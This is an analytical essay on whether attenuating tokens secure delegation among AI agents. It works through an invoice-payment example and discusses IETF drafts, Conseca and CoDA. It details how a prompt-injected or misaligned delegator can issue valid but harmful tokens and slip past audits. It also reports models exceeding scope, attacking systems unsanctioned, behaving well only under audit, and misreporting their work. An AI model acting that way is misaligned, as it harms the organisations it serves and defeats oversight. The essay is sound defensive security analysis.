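# Does it add security to let a language model limit the authority it delegates?

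## What does an attenuating token guarantee, and what does it leave to the delegator?

An attenuating token is a signed digital credential that one program uses to pass part of its authority to another. Anyone who checks the credential can confirm that the recipient got no more authority than the sender had. Security engineers developed the idea for web services, and in 2026 several of them proposed it for AI agents, where the program passing on authority is often a language model.

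Here, an AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which are functions it can call to read a file, send a message or pay a bill. An agent with a large task often splits it and starts other agents, called *subagents*, to do the parts. The agent that passes authority on is the *delegator*. *Authority* is the set of actions, with their permitted arguments, that an agent can bring about, such as paying a particular supplier a particular sum. *Attenuation* is the step at which authority narrows as it passes from one agent to the next. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (Reece, 2026) defines it so that the recipient gets authority "no greater" than the sender's, which means the two can be equal.

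Language models are awkward delegators because they receive both instructions and data as text. An attacker who can put text into a web page, an e-mail or an invoice can sometimes get a model to follow it as if the user had written it, which is called *prompt injection*. A *misaligned model*, one that pursues aims its user or developer did not intend, could misuse its authority with no attacker involved. Designers therefore put an *enforcement point* outside the model. This program checks each proposed action against what the agent may do before the action runs. It is ordinary code, so the wording of an invoice has no influence on it. It reads what each agent may do from the token.

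The tokens derive from *capabilities*, which Dennis and Van Horn described in 1966. A capability is an unforgeable token that identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. Its holder can narrow it before passing it on but cannot widen it. Macaroons, which Birgisson and colleagues published in 2014, brought this to web services by letting any holder add a *caveat*, a restriction that later holders cannot remove. Checking a macaroon requires a secret key. Biscuit, a later format, uses public-key signatures, so a checker needs no secret key. It expresses its rules in a small logic language.

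### The case for attenuation between agents

The most detailed proposal for agents is *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026). It is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Niyikiza works at Tenuo, the company that supplies the reference implementation. He submitted the first version in March 2026 and the current one in June. In October, the draft's status page still listed it as an individual submission that no working group had adopted. According to another IETF draft, *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), several dozen individual drafts address some part of agent identity or delegation. The same draft says that in June the working group for OAuth, the standard by which one application gets limited access to another, added agents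 acting for users to its charter.

When Niyikiza announced the draft to that group, he said the problem was that an agent receives authority for a whole session or workflow and carries it unchanged through every tool call and to every subagent. A token broad enough for the whole workflow is too broad for most of its steps, and an injected instruction, a model's mistake or a compromised component can lead to misuse of the excess authority. OAuth already lets a program exchange its token for a narrower one, but the program must contact an authorization server each time. Agents call tools in quick succession, across organisations and sometimes over poor connections, so Niyikiza wants them to narrow their tokens without contacting the server.

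In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose a similar design as part of a framework for how agents should hand tasks to one another. The paper is a proposal and reports no experiments. They argue that an agent that delegates further should issue a permission restricted to the resources the subtask requires, so that a compromise at the edge of the network does not spread. They criticize the Model Context Protocol, a popular standard for connecting models to tools, for giving callers either full access to a tool or none. They sketch "Delegation Capability Tokens" built on Macaroons or Biscuit that would allow narrower permissions. Their example is a token that gives read-only access to one project folder on a Google Drive server. Each agent further down the chain could add its own restrictions.

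Both arguments are about a sensible delegator and a subagent that goes wrong. That case is realistic, since subagents often do the reading, and the arguments seem sound for it. Whether they also hold when the delegator goes wrong depends on what the token guarantees.

### How a chain of tokens works

The chain in Niyikiza's draft starts with a *root issuer*, normally an authorization server. An agent asks the issuer for certain tools under certain caveats, and the issuer may grant less than the agent asked for. The issuer signs a *root token*, which contains the permitted tools and caveats, an expiry time, a limit on how many times holders may pass authority on, and the public key of the agent that will hold it. The root token sets the *ceiling*, which is the most authority that any agent in the task can receive, whatever the delegator decides later.

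To pass authority on, the delegator writes a *derived token*. It selects tools from those in its own token, the parent, and gives each tool caveats at least as tight as the parent's. It sets an expiry time no later than the parent's and raises the depth counter by one. It then adds a hash (a fingerprint) of the parent token and the subagent's public key, and signs the result with its own private key. The delegator does all this locally, without the root issuer's approval or knowledge. The subagent can repeat the procedure for its own subagents if the depth limit allows.

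A caveat on an argument (the draft's term is "argument constraint") takes one of a few fixed forms, including an exact value, a numerical range and a list of allowed values. The draft keeps the forms simple so that any two enforcement points agree on whether one caveat is at least as tight as another. An exact value is at least as tight as a list that contains it or a range that it falls within. A range is at least as tight as another range if neither of its bounds is looser. Where the draft has no rule for a pair of forms, the enforcement point must refuse. Once a tool carries any caveat, the enforcement point also refuses calls that include an argument the token does not mention or omit one that it does, so a derived token has to constrain exactly the same arguments as its parent.

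To call a tool, the subagent sends the enforcement point the entire chain of tokens, from root to last, with a *proof of possession*, a short statement signed afresh for each call that contains the tool's name, the exact arguments and the time. The enforcement point verifies the root token against the issuer's public key, compares every other token with its parent, compares the proposed call with the last token, and then verifies the proof. If any check fails, it refuses the call. These checks don't require a network connection, but for irreversible actions such as payments the enforcement point must also keep a record of the proofs it has already received.

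The draft sums up its conditions in six invariants:

1. The key that signed a derived token is the key that its parent names as the holder's.
2. Each derivation raises the depth by exactly one, and no holder can exceed the maximum depth or raise it.
3. A derived token expires no later than its parent.
4. A derived token contains no tool that its parent lacks, and each of its caveats is at least as tight as the parent's.
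5. A derived token carries the hash of one particular parent, so nobody can attach it to another.
6. Whoever presents the chain proves control of the private key that matches the last token.

According to Niyikiza, only the fourth invariant is new; the others rest on well-tested cryptography. The formal verification of the fourth is unfinished, but an automated search of cases with up to eight constraints and eight values has so far found no counterexample. The guarantee could still be flawed, but nothing below depends on such a flaw, so we can assume that the fourth invariant holds perfectly.

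### Narrower than the parent, or no more than the subtask needs

Write C(T) for the set of tool calls, each with its arguments, that a token T permits. The central guarantee is then

C(child) ⊆ C(parent).

Child authority is a subset of parent authority. By induction, every token in the chain stays within the root token.

What a user wants is something else. Let N be the set of calls that the subtask needs. The user would like

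C(child) ⊆ N,

or in words, child authority is no more than the subtask needs. (The child also has to cover N, or the subtask fails.) A token that permits anything outside N is an *over-grant*. As long as the parent token covers the subtask, the second property implies the first. The first does not imply the second, and the quickest way to see this is to copy the parent. A delegator that passes on all its authority unchanged produces a derived token with C(child) = C(parent), which is a subset. Niyikiza acknowledges that such a token is "technically valid" and does nothing for least privilege, the principle that a program should hold only the authority its job requires. He leaves it in because it has honest uses, such as moving authority to a new key, and suggests that enforcement points may log it as an anomaly.

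A copied token is at least conspicuous. Consider a company whose agent pays invoices. The root token allows payments to any of 40 approved suppliers, up to 5,000 euros each. The agent now delegates one invoice to a subagent, and that subtask needs 480 euros to go to supplier 17. Somewhere in its reading, though, the delegator has met an injected instruction, and it issues a token for up to 5,000 euros to supplier 31. In the draft's vocabulary the tokens look like this:

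| | Root token | Token the subtask needs | Token from the injected delegator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | pay | pay | pay |
| Supplier | one of 40 listed | exactly 17 | exactly 31 |
| Amount in euros | 0 to 5,000 | exactly 480 | 0 to 5,000 |
| Depth | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Expiry | in 60 minutes | in 30 minutes | in 30 minutes |
| Verdict of the check | valid | valid | valid |

Suppliers 17 and 31 are both on the root token's list, so either exact value passes. The amount 480 is within the root's range. The injected token's range is identical to the root's, which passes because a derived range only has to be at least as tight. Both derived tokens constrain the same two arguments as the root, contain its hash, and have a valid signature, since the delegator signed them. When the subagent presents the injected token and asks to pay supplier 31 the full 5,000 euros, the enforcement point allows the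 payment.

The injected token permits nothing that the subtask needs, so its overlap with N is empty. It still looks rather careful, because it rules out 39 of the 40 suppliers and halves the remaining lifetime, and it would not appear in a log of unnarrowed tokens. How much a delegator has narrowed a token is therefore a poor guide to whether it kept the right permissions.

The root token's limits still hold. The enforcement point would refuse a token that named a supplier outside the 40, allowed 6,000 euros, or added a refund tool. An attacker with no foothold among the approved suppliers can therefore cause misdirected payments but has no obvious way to collect the money. This protection is valuable, but it comes from the root token, and the company would have it even if the delegator never narrowed anything.

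A stricter check of the same inputs could not catch the second token. The draft's checking procedure receives the chain, the trusted root keys, the tool, the arguments and the proof of possession, but not the subtask. If the user had asked the agent to settle an order of uncertain price with supplier 31, the same token would have been reasonable to issue. A program that receives identical inputs in the two cases cannot accept one and refuse the other. To tell them apart, it would need some description of the task from a source that the injected text had not reached.

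The same limit applies in a related draft, *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026), which aims to converge with Niyikiza's. It computes each derived token as the overlap between the parent's authority P and a request R. Asor notes that the result stays within P "for every R", which includes any R that an attacker wrote. A request for supplier 31 up to 5,000 euros is granted unchanged, while a request for any supplier and a million euros returns the entire root token. Asor's security section has a heading on over-broad delegation, but under it Asor promises only that a child cannot exercise authority that the parent lacked.

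### What the draft claims to stop

Niyikiza is more careful about this and separates the threats that the tokens mitigate from those they do not. Suppose that the delegator behaves well and the subagent, holding the token for 480 euros to supplier 17, opens a poisoned invoice. If the injected text leads the subagent to request a payment to supplier 31, the enforcement point will block it. It will also block a payment of 4,800 euros if the subagent misplaces a decimal point. The subagent cannot issue itself a wider token, or present its token as part of another task that allows the same payments. A thief who copies the token cannot use it without the subagent's private key. None of these protections relies on a model's judgement at the moment of attack.

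The listed threats that the scheme does not mitigate include a root issuer that grants too much and an enforcement point that skips its checks, since the scheme depends on both. Someone who steals a private key can do everything its token permits until the token expires. Theft of a model's weights or instructions is out of scope. The most important limitation for delegation is that the tokens do not control which permitted calls an agent makes, in what order or how many times. Even the well-chosen token therefore allows more than it appears to, because C(T) defines which calls are permitted without limiting how many times they can be made. The enforcement point will refuse a second use of the same proof, but the subagent can sign a new proof and pay supplier 17 another 480 euros, and keep doing so until the token expires. Niyikiza leaves this problem to rate limits, audit logs and monitoring.

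He lists the *confused deputy* among the mitigated threats, but this claim needs qualification. Hardy described the problem in 1988: a program with its own authority accepts a target named by someone else, and so uses that authority for a purpose its owner never approved. Capabilities address this by joining the target and the authority in one object. If the subagent's token covers only supplier 17, nobody can redirect the subagent to supplier 31. In the payment example, however, the delegator took the supplier's number from the wrong source while holding a token valid for all 40 suppliers, so the target and the authority were joined only after the confusion had occurred. The draft acknowledges that an agent whose token covers several resources can still be steered among them, and it recommends scoping tokens as narrowly as the task permits. The root issuer would have to follow that advice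 for the delegator's own token, but may not know yet which invoices will arrive.

Attenuation also leaves the delegator's own authority intact, as Neil Madden pointed out on the OAuth mailing list after the June announcement. Adding a caveat to a macaroon removes the key material of the wider version, so a recipient cannot recover it. In Niyikiza's scheme the parent token stays valid, and the subagent has a copy because it must present the whole chain. Niki Niyikiza (2026) answered that the copy is harmless without the parent holder's private key, and that the parent stays valid by design, because a delegator often derives several narrow tokens for different subagents while keeping its own authority to call tools and delegate further. Both replies hold up, but because the parent stays valid, a prompt-injected delegator that can call the payment tool itself can present the root token as a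 chain of one and pay supplier 31 directly.

Niyikiza acknowledges the problem most plainly in the draft's discussion of depth limits. An enforcement point trusts every intermediate holder to have attenuated soundly, and a compromised or misdirected holder can "narrow constraints in ways that serve an attacker's goals" without violating any invariant. The supplier 31 token is one example, and a manipulated delegator can use the same freedom in other ways. Niyikiza proposes limiting the number of derivations, which limits how many holders an enforcement point has to trust in this way. That helps with long chains, but the payment example needed only one derivation, and a root token that allowed none would leave the delegator to make the payments itself.

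Tomašev and colleagues ask for the stronger property, that a permission cover only what the subtask requires. The tokens they propose cannot ensure this on their own, for the reasons already given, but two other parts of their framework are relevant. "Meta-permissions" would govern which permissions a given delegator may grant. And an agent that lacks the knowledge to judge whether other agents are capable or trustworthy might have to consult an external verifier, a third party that reviews and approves the proposed transfer of permissions. This check is meant for an ignorant delegator. Their catalogue of threats does include hostile text that hijacks an agent, under the name "agent traps", but they do not connect it to the permissions that a hijacked delegator would then issue. A verifier could in principle catch the token for supplier 31 if it learned about the invoice from a source other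 than the delegator.

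## What can a manipulated delegator do without breaking the token's rules?

A manipulated delegator can cause harm in at least five ways with tokens that pass every check. All five are possible in the payment example, where the delegator is supposed to have a subagent pay supplier 17 the 480 euros on an invoice. Suppose that supplier 31, also on the approved list of 40, is working with the attacker.

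| What the delegator does | Supplier it can pay or lets the subagent pay | Amount in euros | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts itself | any of the 40 | 0 to 5,000 | The delegator pays supplier 31 directly |
| Passes everything on | any of the 40 | 0 to 5,000 | Text that the subagent reads can redirect the payment |
| Narrows to the attacker's target | exactly 31 | 0 to 5,000 | The subagent can pay only the attacker |
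| Invents a harmful subtask | exactly 31 | exactly 4,300 | The subagent pays a deposit that nobody ordered |
| Narrows too far | exactly 17 | exactly 48 | The enforcement point refuses the real payment |

The simplest thing a manipulated delegator can do is act directly, because it keeps all its own authority when it derives a token for a subagent. Niyikiza recommends that agents which plan work and agents which call tools hold different keys, but this is advice to whoever deploys the system. Unless the deployment adds its own rules, the enforcement point does not check an agent's role and accepts a payment request signed with the planning agent's key like any other. A company could also block the delegator from using the payment tool, but this would only slightly inconvenience the attacker, who would then need the delegator to start a subagent to make the payment.

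If the delegator passes on all its authority, the attacker can split the attack into two harmless-looking halves. The text that reaches the delegator can advise giving full payment permission to whoever settles the invoice, in case the total changes, without mentioning supplier 31. Text in the invoice that the subagent reads then names supplier 31 as the target. An exact copy of the root token may show up in a log of unnarrowed tokens, but narrowing the token slightly, to an upper limit of 4,999 euros or a list of 39 suppliers, avoids that.

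If a manipulated delegator narrows the token to the attacker's target and words the task to match, the attacker doesn't need to manipulate the subagent too. A sound subagent will make the payment, since it has little reason to object to an instruction that comes from its own delegator and that the token permits.

An invented subtask is the hardest case for the theory. The user wanted the subagent's token to permit only what the subtask needs, or C(child) ⊆ N. Suppose the delegator tells the subagent to pay supplier 31 a deposit of 4,300 euros on a new order, and issues a token for exactly that supplier and sum. Then C(child) = N, but the company still loses 4,300 euros, because N depends on the subtask and the delegator chose the subtask. To protect the user, the check would have to compare the token with what the user's own task needs.

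The delegator can also spread a theft over several subagents, because the depth limit restricts the length of a chain but not the number of tokens a holder can derive from the same parent. Ten subagents could each receive a token for one payment of 430 euros to supplier 31, and each token would look modest on its own.

A manipulated delegator can narrow a subagent's authority too far, because the token's rules set an upper limit on that authority but no lower limit. If the token has a misplaced decimal point, the enforcement point refuses the 480-euro payment that the company owes supplier 17. The late payment loses no money directly and is a minor harm, but a delegator could similarly stop a subagent from disabling a stolen account, which may be all the attacker wants. Operators who see a series of refusals may also blame the configuration and loosen it.

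### Why a narrow token can mislead an auditor

An auditor who checks the company's log for tokens with too much authority could not use narrowness to distinguish the token the invoice needed from the one for the invented deposit. Each allows only one combination of arguments, supplier 17 and 480 euros for the invoice and supplier 31 and 4,300 euros for the deposit. If a sound delegator had allowed up to 600 euros in case of delivery charges, its token would look worse than either because it would be broader.

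A narrow token is evidence of good behaviour only if sound delegators narrow more often than manipulated ones. Sound delegators may well narrow more often than those that fail by accident. But an attacker who knows about the audit can make a manipulated delegator narrow just as often or more, because the attacker loses nothing by asking for an exact value. Suppose, using invented figures, that sound delegators write exact tokens 60 percent of the time and manipulated ones 95 percent of the time. An exact token then raises the odds that the delegator was manipulated by a factor of about 1.6.

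The chain's signatures show the auditor which key signed each token and which parent the token came from, which helps once somebody has noticed the theft. To judge whether supplier 31 was the right choice, the auditor needs the purchase order or some other record that the attacker could not write. The delegator's own explanation would not settle this, because the model that made the choice would write it after reading the same text.

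### The confused deputy

Programmers met this problem long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept its compiler, the program that translates customers' code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file there, so the engineers gave it permission to write to SYSX. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output. One customer named the billing file, which was also in SYSX, and the compiler overwrote it.

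Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and no way to tell the operating system which one to use for each file. The engineers first added a system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Under the capability scheme Hardy prefers, the customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name, so a customer without access to the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

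In the payment example, the delegator is in the compiler's position. Whoever wrote the invoice has no right to make the company pay anyone, so the number 31 alone would achieve nothing under Hardy's scheme. But the delegator uses the company's authority to turn the number into a token, and the subagent that receives the token isn't confused.

The delegator is worse off than the compiler because a language model can lose track of whether the user or the invoice supplied the number. The compiler's code kept the statistics file and the customer's file apart, and just couldn't express the difference.

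The tokens also fall short of Hardy's capabilities, because a caveat names the supplier and Niyikiza leaves the payment tool to work out which account the name refers to. If an attacker has changed the bank details stored for supplier 17, the payment goes to the attacker even with the well-chosen token.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk's *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* formally defines freedom from confused deputy attacks and describes how it relates to information-flow integrity, which means, roughly, that untrusted inputs do not influence trusted actions. The token's checks test the resulting supplier number but not what influenced it.

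Many agents lack even these checks. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited the public source code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. The audit examined whether each toolkit compares the values in a model's tool call with a policy before running the call, and refuses by default.

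LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit all control which tools the model can use, but none of them checks whether the arguments it passes to those tools are safe unless a developer adds that check. LangChain may check that the arguments have the right form, but a well-formed account number can still belong to an attacker. LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists and then calls it with the arguments the model supplied. Stripe's toolkit restricts the kinds of action the model can take and relies on the limits of the developer's access key, but within those limits it forwards the amounts and customers the model chose.

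To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed tool call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's normal code carried it out against a simulated payment system. He then sent the same call through ScopeGate, his own checking program, which compared the account with a list of verified accounts and rejected the call. ScopeGate also rejected all 48 prepared attempts to get round it, and all 29 unauthorized calls from a model that received the reason for each rejection. An earlier version had let through a payment whose amount was the special value "not a number". Because the tests are small and he was testing his own program, they support his finding about the toolkits better than they support any general claim about ScopeGate.

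Attenuating tokens would fill this gap, since the enforcement point checks each argument against a caveat. Mellafe Zuvic would still reject caveats written by a model, because he wants no part of the policy to come from model output, even indirectly. He calls a design in which the model sets its own scope "circular", because the injection that corrupts the call could also corrupt the scope.

He is right about a manipulated delegator, because the enforcement point would compare a payment to supplier 31 with a caveat that the same injection produced. The objection doesn't apply to the root token's limits, as long as no model wrote them. It also doesn't apply when only the subagent goes wrong. If the delegator had not been manipulated when it wrote the caveats, they restrain the subagent just as well as the same caveats from a human operator would.

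### Mistaken, injected and misaligned delegators

An enforcement point treats a bad token the same way whatever caused it, but the cause affects how often bad tokens occur, how much damage they do and what might prevent them.

A mistaken delegator has no adversary steering it, so its errors have no particular target. It might misread a supplier number, or pass on the whole root token because working out the right caveats takes effort. A wrong number will often be missing from the approved list, so the enforcement point will refuse the token. An honest supplier that receives an unexpected payment may well return it. Better models and ordinary testing should make such errors rarer.

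A delegator under prompt injection acts for whoever wrote the injected text, so it makes the errors that do the most damage. But the injection has no effect until the text arrives, so any caveats the delegator fixed before then still hold.

A misaligned delegator could misuse its authority without being manipulated by an attacker. If it had unwanted aims from the start, the caveats it wrote before reading anything deserve no more trust than later ones. It could also behave well whenever it expected an audit and otherwise choose the action people were least likely to notice, perhaps inventing a subtask and giving it a token that fits perfectly.

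Some evidence from 2026 suggests that frontier agents exceed the scope people give them. In September OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that the model had regressed on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". The model went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and at times turned to external tools even where this might be unsafe. It was also less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done.

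Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and avoiding "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets difficult. Delegators face a similar trade-off when they write caveats, because a token that is too restrictive makes the subagent fail, while one that is too permissive rarely does. Training against laziness could conceivably encourage delegators to grant too much authority.

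The UK AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), it occasionally did so even after the testers rewrote the instructions to define the permitted scope more clearly. It often asked for permission first, and sometimes treated an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement as approval.

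The testers had switched off safeguards designed to block such attacks, and the model may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. Such behaviour has also occurred outside simulations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine evaluation.

By contrast, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra keeps to its authorized scope better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and is significantly more robust to prompt injection. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it was flagged about half as often for serious misbehaviour. AISI's and OpenAI's findings can both be true, because AISI tested a particular kind of cyberattack and OpenAI tested a broader range of work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures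 does not establish reliability across settings.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. An auditor who asked a delegator with this tendency why it had chosen supplier 31 might get an incomplete answer.

None of this evidence measures how models write caveats. An agent that ignores the boundaries of a security test may or may not issue bad tokens when it delegates an invoice task. The evidence is a reason to include misaligned delegators in the analysis, but it doesn't show how common they are.

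### How much narrowing saves

Caveats from an unreliable delegator can still be worth having. This example assumes that each run of the task makes one payment, although the tokens don't enforce this. If only the subagent is manipulated, any payment has to satisfy the subagent's token, which limits the loss to 480 euros. If the delegator is manipulated, it can use the root token itself or derive a token with any part of the root token's authority, so the loss can reach the root token's limit of 5,000 euros.

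Let q be the probability that the delegator is manipulated, and p the probability that the subagent is manipulated given a sound delegator. The expected loss per run is at most

q × 5,000 + (1 − q) × p × 480.

If the delegator never narrowed anything, the subagent would hold the root token's full authority, and the 480 would become 5,000. The table shows both bounds for p = 0.2. The probabilities are invented only to illustrate the formula.

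| q | Bound without narrowing, in euros | Bound with narrowing, in euros | Reduction | Worst case, with or without narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,200 | 341 | 72% | 5,000 |
| 0.2 | 1,800 | 1,077 | 40% | 5,000 |
| 0.5 | 3,000 | 2,548 | 15% | 5,000 |

The worst case is the same for any q above zero, because the delegator could still spend up to the root token's limit. But the expected loss falls, and for q = 0.05 it falls a great deal. The figure of 480 is somewhat pessimistic, because the subagent's token permits only the payment that the company wanted to make. A manipulated subagent can do harm with it only if the payment was wrong in some other way, for example because the goods never arrived.

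Once the subagent's token is tightly restricted, most of the remaining risk comes from the delegator. In the first row, the delegator accounts for 250 of the 341 euros, and even a subagent token that permitted nothing would not reduce that amount. If the company lowered the root token's limit to 1,000 euros, the bound would drop to 141 euros with the same two models.

The first row assumes that the subagent is easier to manipulate than the delegator. That would fit a system where a strong model delegates most of the reading to cheaper ones. In a test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic found that 12 cheaper models attempted an unauthorized action in 60 percent of attacked trials on average, compared with 19 percent for 15 flagship models. Some models in both groups differed greatly from their group's average, and the trials tested tool calling rather than delegation.

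q is also fixed in the table, but attackers adapt. Without narrowing, both agents can spend up to 5,000 euros, and an attacker will try whichever is easier to reach, which is often the subagent. Narrowing limits the subagent to paying at most 480 euros, and only to supplier 17. An attacker at supplier 31 then gains nothing directly from manipulating the subagent and has a strong incentive to target the delegator instead, perhaps by planting text that the subagent will repeat in its report.

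If narrowing raised q from 0.05 to about 0.225 in this way, with p still at 0.2, the bound would return to 1,200 euros and the benefit would be gone. Attackers would have to succeed against the delegator more than four times as often. Whether they can depends largely on how much of their text reaches the delegator before it writes the caveats.

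## Does it help if the model sets the limits before it reads untrusted text?

A limit that a model sets before it reads any hostile text can still hold after an attacker has manipulated that model. Suppose the user writes, "Pay supplier 17 the 480 euros on its invoice." The model reads only that sentence and writes a caveat that allows only a payment of 480 euros to supplier 17. It then opens the invoice, which contains an injected instruction to pay supplier 31. Even if the model obeys, the enforcement point refuses the payment because it doesn't match the caveat, which the attacker had no chance to influence.

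The text the model reads first must be *trusted input*, meaning text the designer assumes no attacker can write. This is usually the user's request and the developer's configuration. The model must also lose the wider authority it started with, which it keeps for as long as it has the root token's private key. One solution is for an ordinary program to keep that key, sign a derived token with the caveats the model proposed, and give the delegator only the derived token's key.

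Limiting the delegator to 480 euros in this way would lower both the expected loss and the worst case. The earlier example assumed a 5 percent chance of a manipulated delegator and a 20 percent chance of a manipulated subagent. With the limit, the bound on the expected loss in that example would fall from 341 euros to (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2) × 480, or about 115 euros, and the worst case would fall from 5,000 euros to 480. Both reductions assume that the model chose the right limit.

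### Programs that give up privileges

Operating systems have long let programs set limits before they read untrusted data. OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, divides its server into two processes. A small monitor keeps administrator rights, and a process with very few rights handles data from people who have not yet logged in. An attacker who takes over the second process can make the monitor perform only a few fixed operations, such as checking a password.

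On OpenBSD, a program can call the pledge function to declare which kinds of operation it will use from then on. It can give up more later but can't regain any, and the operating system kills it if it tries one it has given up. Capsicum, a mechanism in FreeBSD, lets a program open the files and connections it needs and then enter a mode in which it can reach nothing else. The network tool tcpdump can open its source of packets and enter this mode before it parses packets that a stranger may have sent.

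Agents often start without such limits. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) reports that coding agents get broad access to files, passwords and networks as soon as someone installs them, contrary to the principle of least privilege.

The analogy holds for enforcement. A hostile invoice can't widen a token, just as a hostile packet can't restore rights that tcpdump has given up. But the limits are chosen differently. A programmer who adds a call to pledge knows what the program does on every run, and colleagues can review that line before release. A model writes a new limit for each task, usually without review, and can write a bad one even when no attacker is present. The model's limit also has to be more precise. A limit typical of pledge, such as allowing only the payment tool, would not stop the money from going to supplier 31.

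### Conseca

In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) built Conseca, a system for language-model agents, on this principle. When the user submits a request, Conseca makes a separate call to a language model, the policy generator. The generator receives the request, the tool documentation, some example policies and any context the developer has marked as trusted. In the prototype, the trusted context consisted of the user's name, the date and time, e-mail addresses and categories, and file and directory names. The generator did not receive the contents of files or e-mails.

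For each tool call, the generator writes whether the agent may make it, a condition on the arguments, and a short reason that people can read. In one example, Alice asks the agent to go through her unread work e-mails and answer the urgent ones. The policy lets the agent send mail from Alice to addresses at work.com if the subject contains "urgent", and it forbids deleting mail. Ordinary code checks each command the agent proposes against these conditions. When it refuses a command, it returns the reason, and the agent can try something else. The agent itself reads everything, including hostile e-mails, but it can't change the policy. (Progent, another system of this kind, also starts with a policy based on the user's request but can revise it later.)

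Tsai and Bagdasarian tested the prototype with Gemini 1.5 Pro on a Linux machine that they had filled with files and mailboxes for ten users. They wrote 20 tasks, such as e-mailing a backup of important files, and ran each one five times. The agent completed an average of 14.0 of the 20 tasks with no policy and 12.0 with Conseca. It completed 12.2 under a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, and none under one that forbade all changes. Conseca and the permissive fixed policy reduced the number of completed tasks by about the same amount, and for a similar reason. Both blocked steps that the task didn't strictly need but that this rather basic agent relied on.

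The security test used a planted e-mail in which an employee asked for copies of all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. Without a policy, the agent forwarded the messages even when the user had only asked it to categorize e-mails. With Conseca, the policy blocked forwarding in every task except the one that told the agent to perform the tasks in urgent e-mails. This is weak evidence about a determined attacker, because the test used only one planted message, which was not written to get around the policy. Under Alice's example policy, a manipulated agent could also send text from her private e-mails to any colleague under the subject "urgent".

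### CoDA's objection and its own results

Conseca mostly avoids a weakness that *Only What You've Signed Up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) attributes to it. The paper objects that when a model has to write and enforce a policy at run time, its behaviour "remains exposed to the injection itself", and it names Conseca as an example. But Conseca's generator writes the policy before the agent opens any e-mail, and no model enforces it. The paper also cites earlier work in which adaptive attacks, which adjust the injected text until it beats the defence, succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences tested. Those attacks are a serious problem for a guardrail model that reads suspicious text to judge it. Conseca's generator never reads that text, so the objection applies only if an attacker can write part of the context that the developer trusted.

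Cardei and colleagues rely on the same isolation in their system, CoDA. It works with diffusion language models, which draft a whole passage and refine it in steps. At each step, CoDA suppresses wording that would break a policy, such as a forbidden recipient. They compared policies from two sources. Models drafted the "oracle" policies, and people then checked and revised them over several rounds. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5 wrote the others, each producing one policy per task from the user's request, the tool descriptions and definitions of the available limits.

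They tested both kinds on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does banking, travel, office and chat tasks while reading data that contains injected instructions. The attacker could try up to 100 versions of the injection in each scenario and learn from every failure. The *attack success rate* is the share of attacked runs in which the agent carried out the attacker's intended action. These are the Banking results for DiffusionGemma, the more capable of the two diffusion models in the main tests:

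| Who wrote the policy | Attack success rate | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no policy) | 77.8% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.0% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.8% | 54.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 52.1% |
| Model draft revised by people ("oracle") | 0% | 44.4% |

In the other three areas, no attack succeeded against either kind of policy. With the second diffusion model, LLaDA-2 Mini, attacks on the model-written policies succeeded in 8 to 14 percent of Banking scenarios and up to 3.7 percent of chat scenarios, so these policies removed most of the risk. A guardrail that relies on a model to recognize the injection did a little better on Banking, at 6.3 percent, but it also failed in some office and chat scenarios.

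The policy writers never read an injection, so the remaining breaches must have happened because the policies were too loose from the start. All the breaches of model-written policies were in banking and chat tasks, which suggests that the cause is how CoDA sets limits for those tasks. It takes the permitted recipients from the user's request, and if it finds none there, it doesn't restrict recipients. For travel and office tasks, it withholds the action until an approved source has supplied the value.

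The oracle policies were subject to the same rule but allowed no breaches, perhaps because the people who revised them withheld the payment tool in doubtful cases. Withholding it would also explain why the agent completed fewer Banking tasks under these policies. Cardei and colleagues treat the policies as an upper bound because they refined some of them using test results.

### How accurately models choose limits without an attacker

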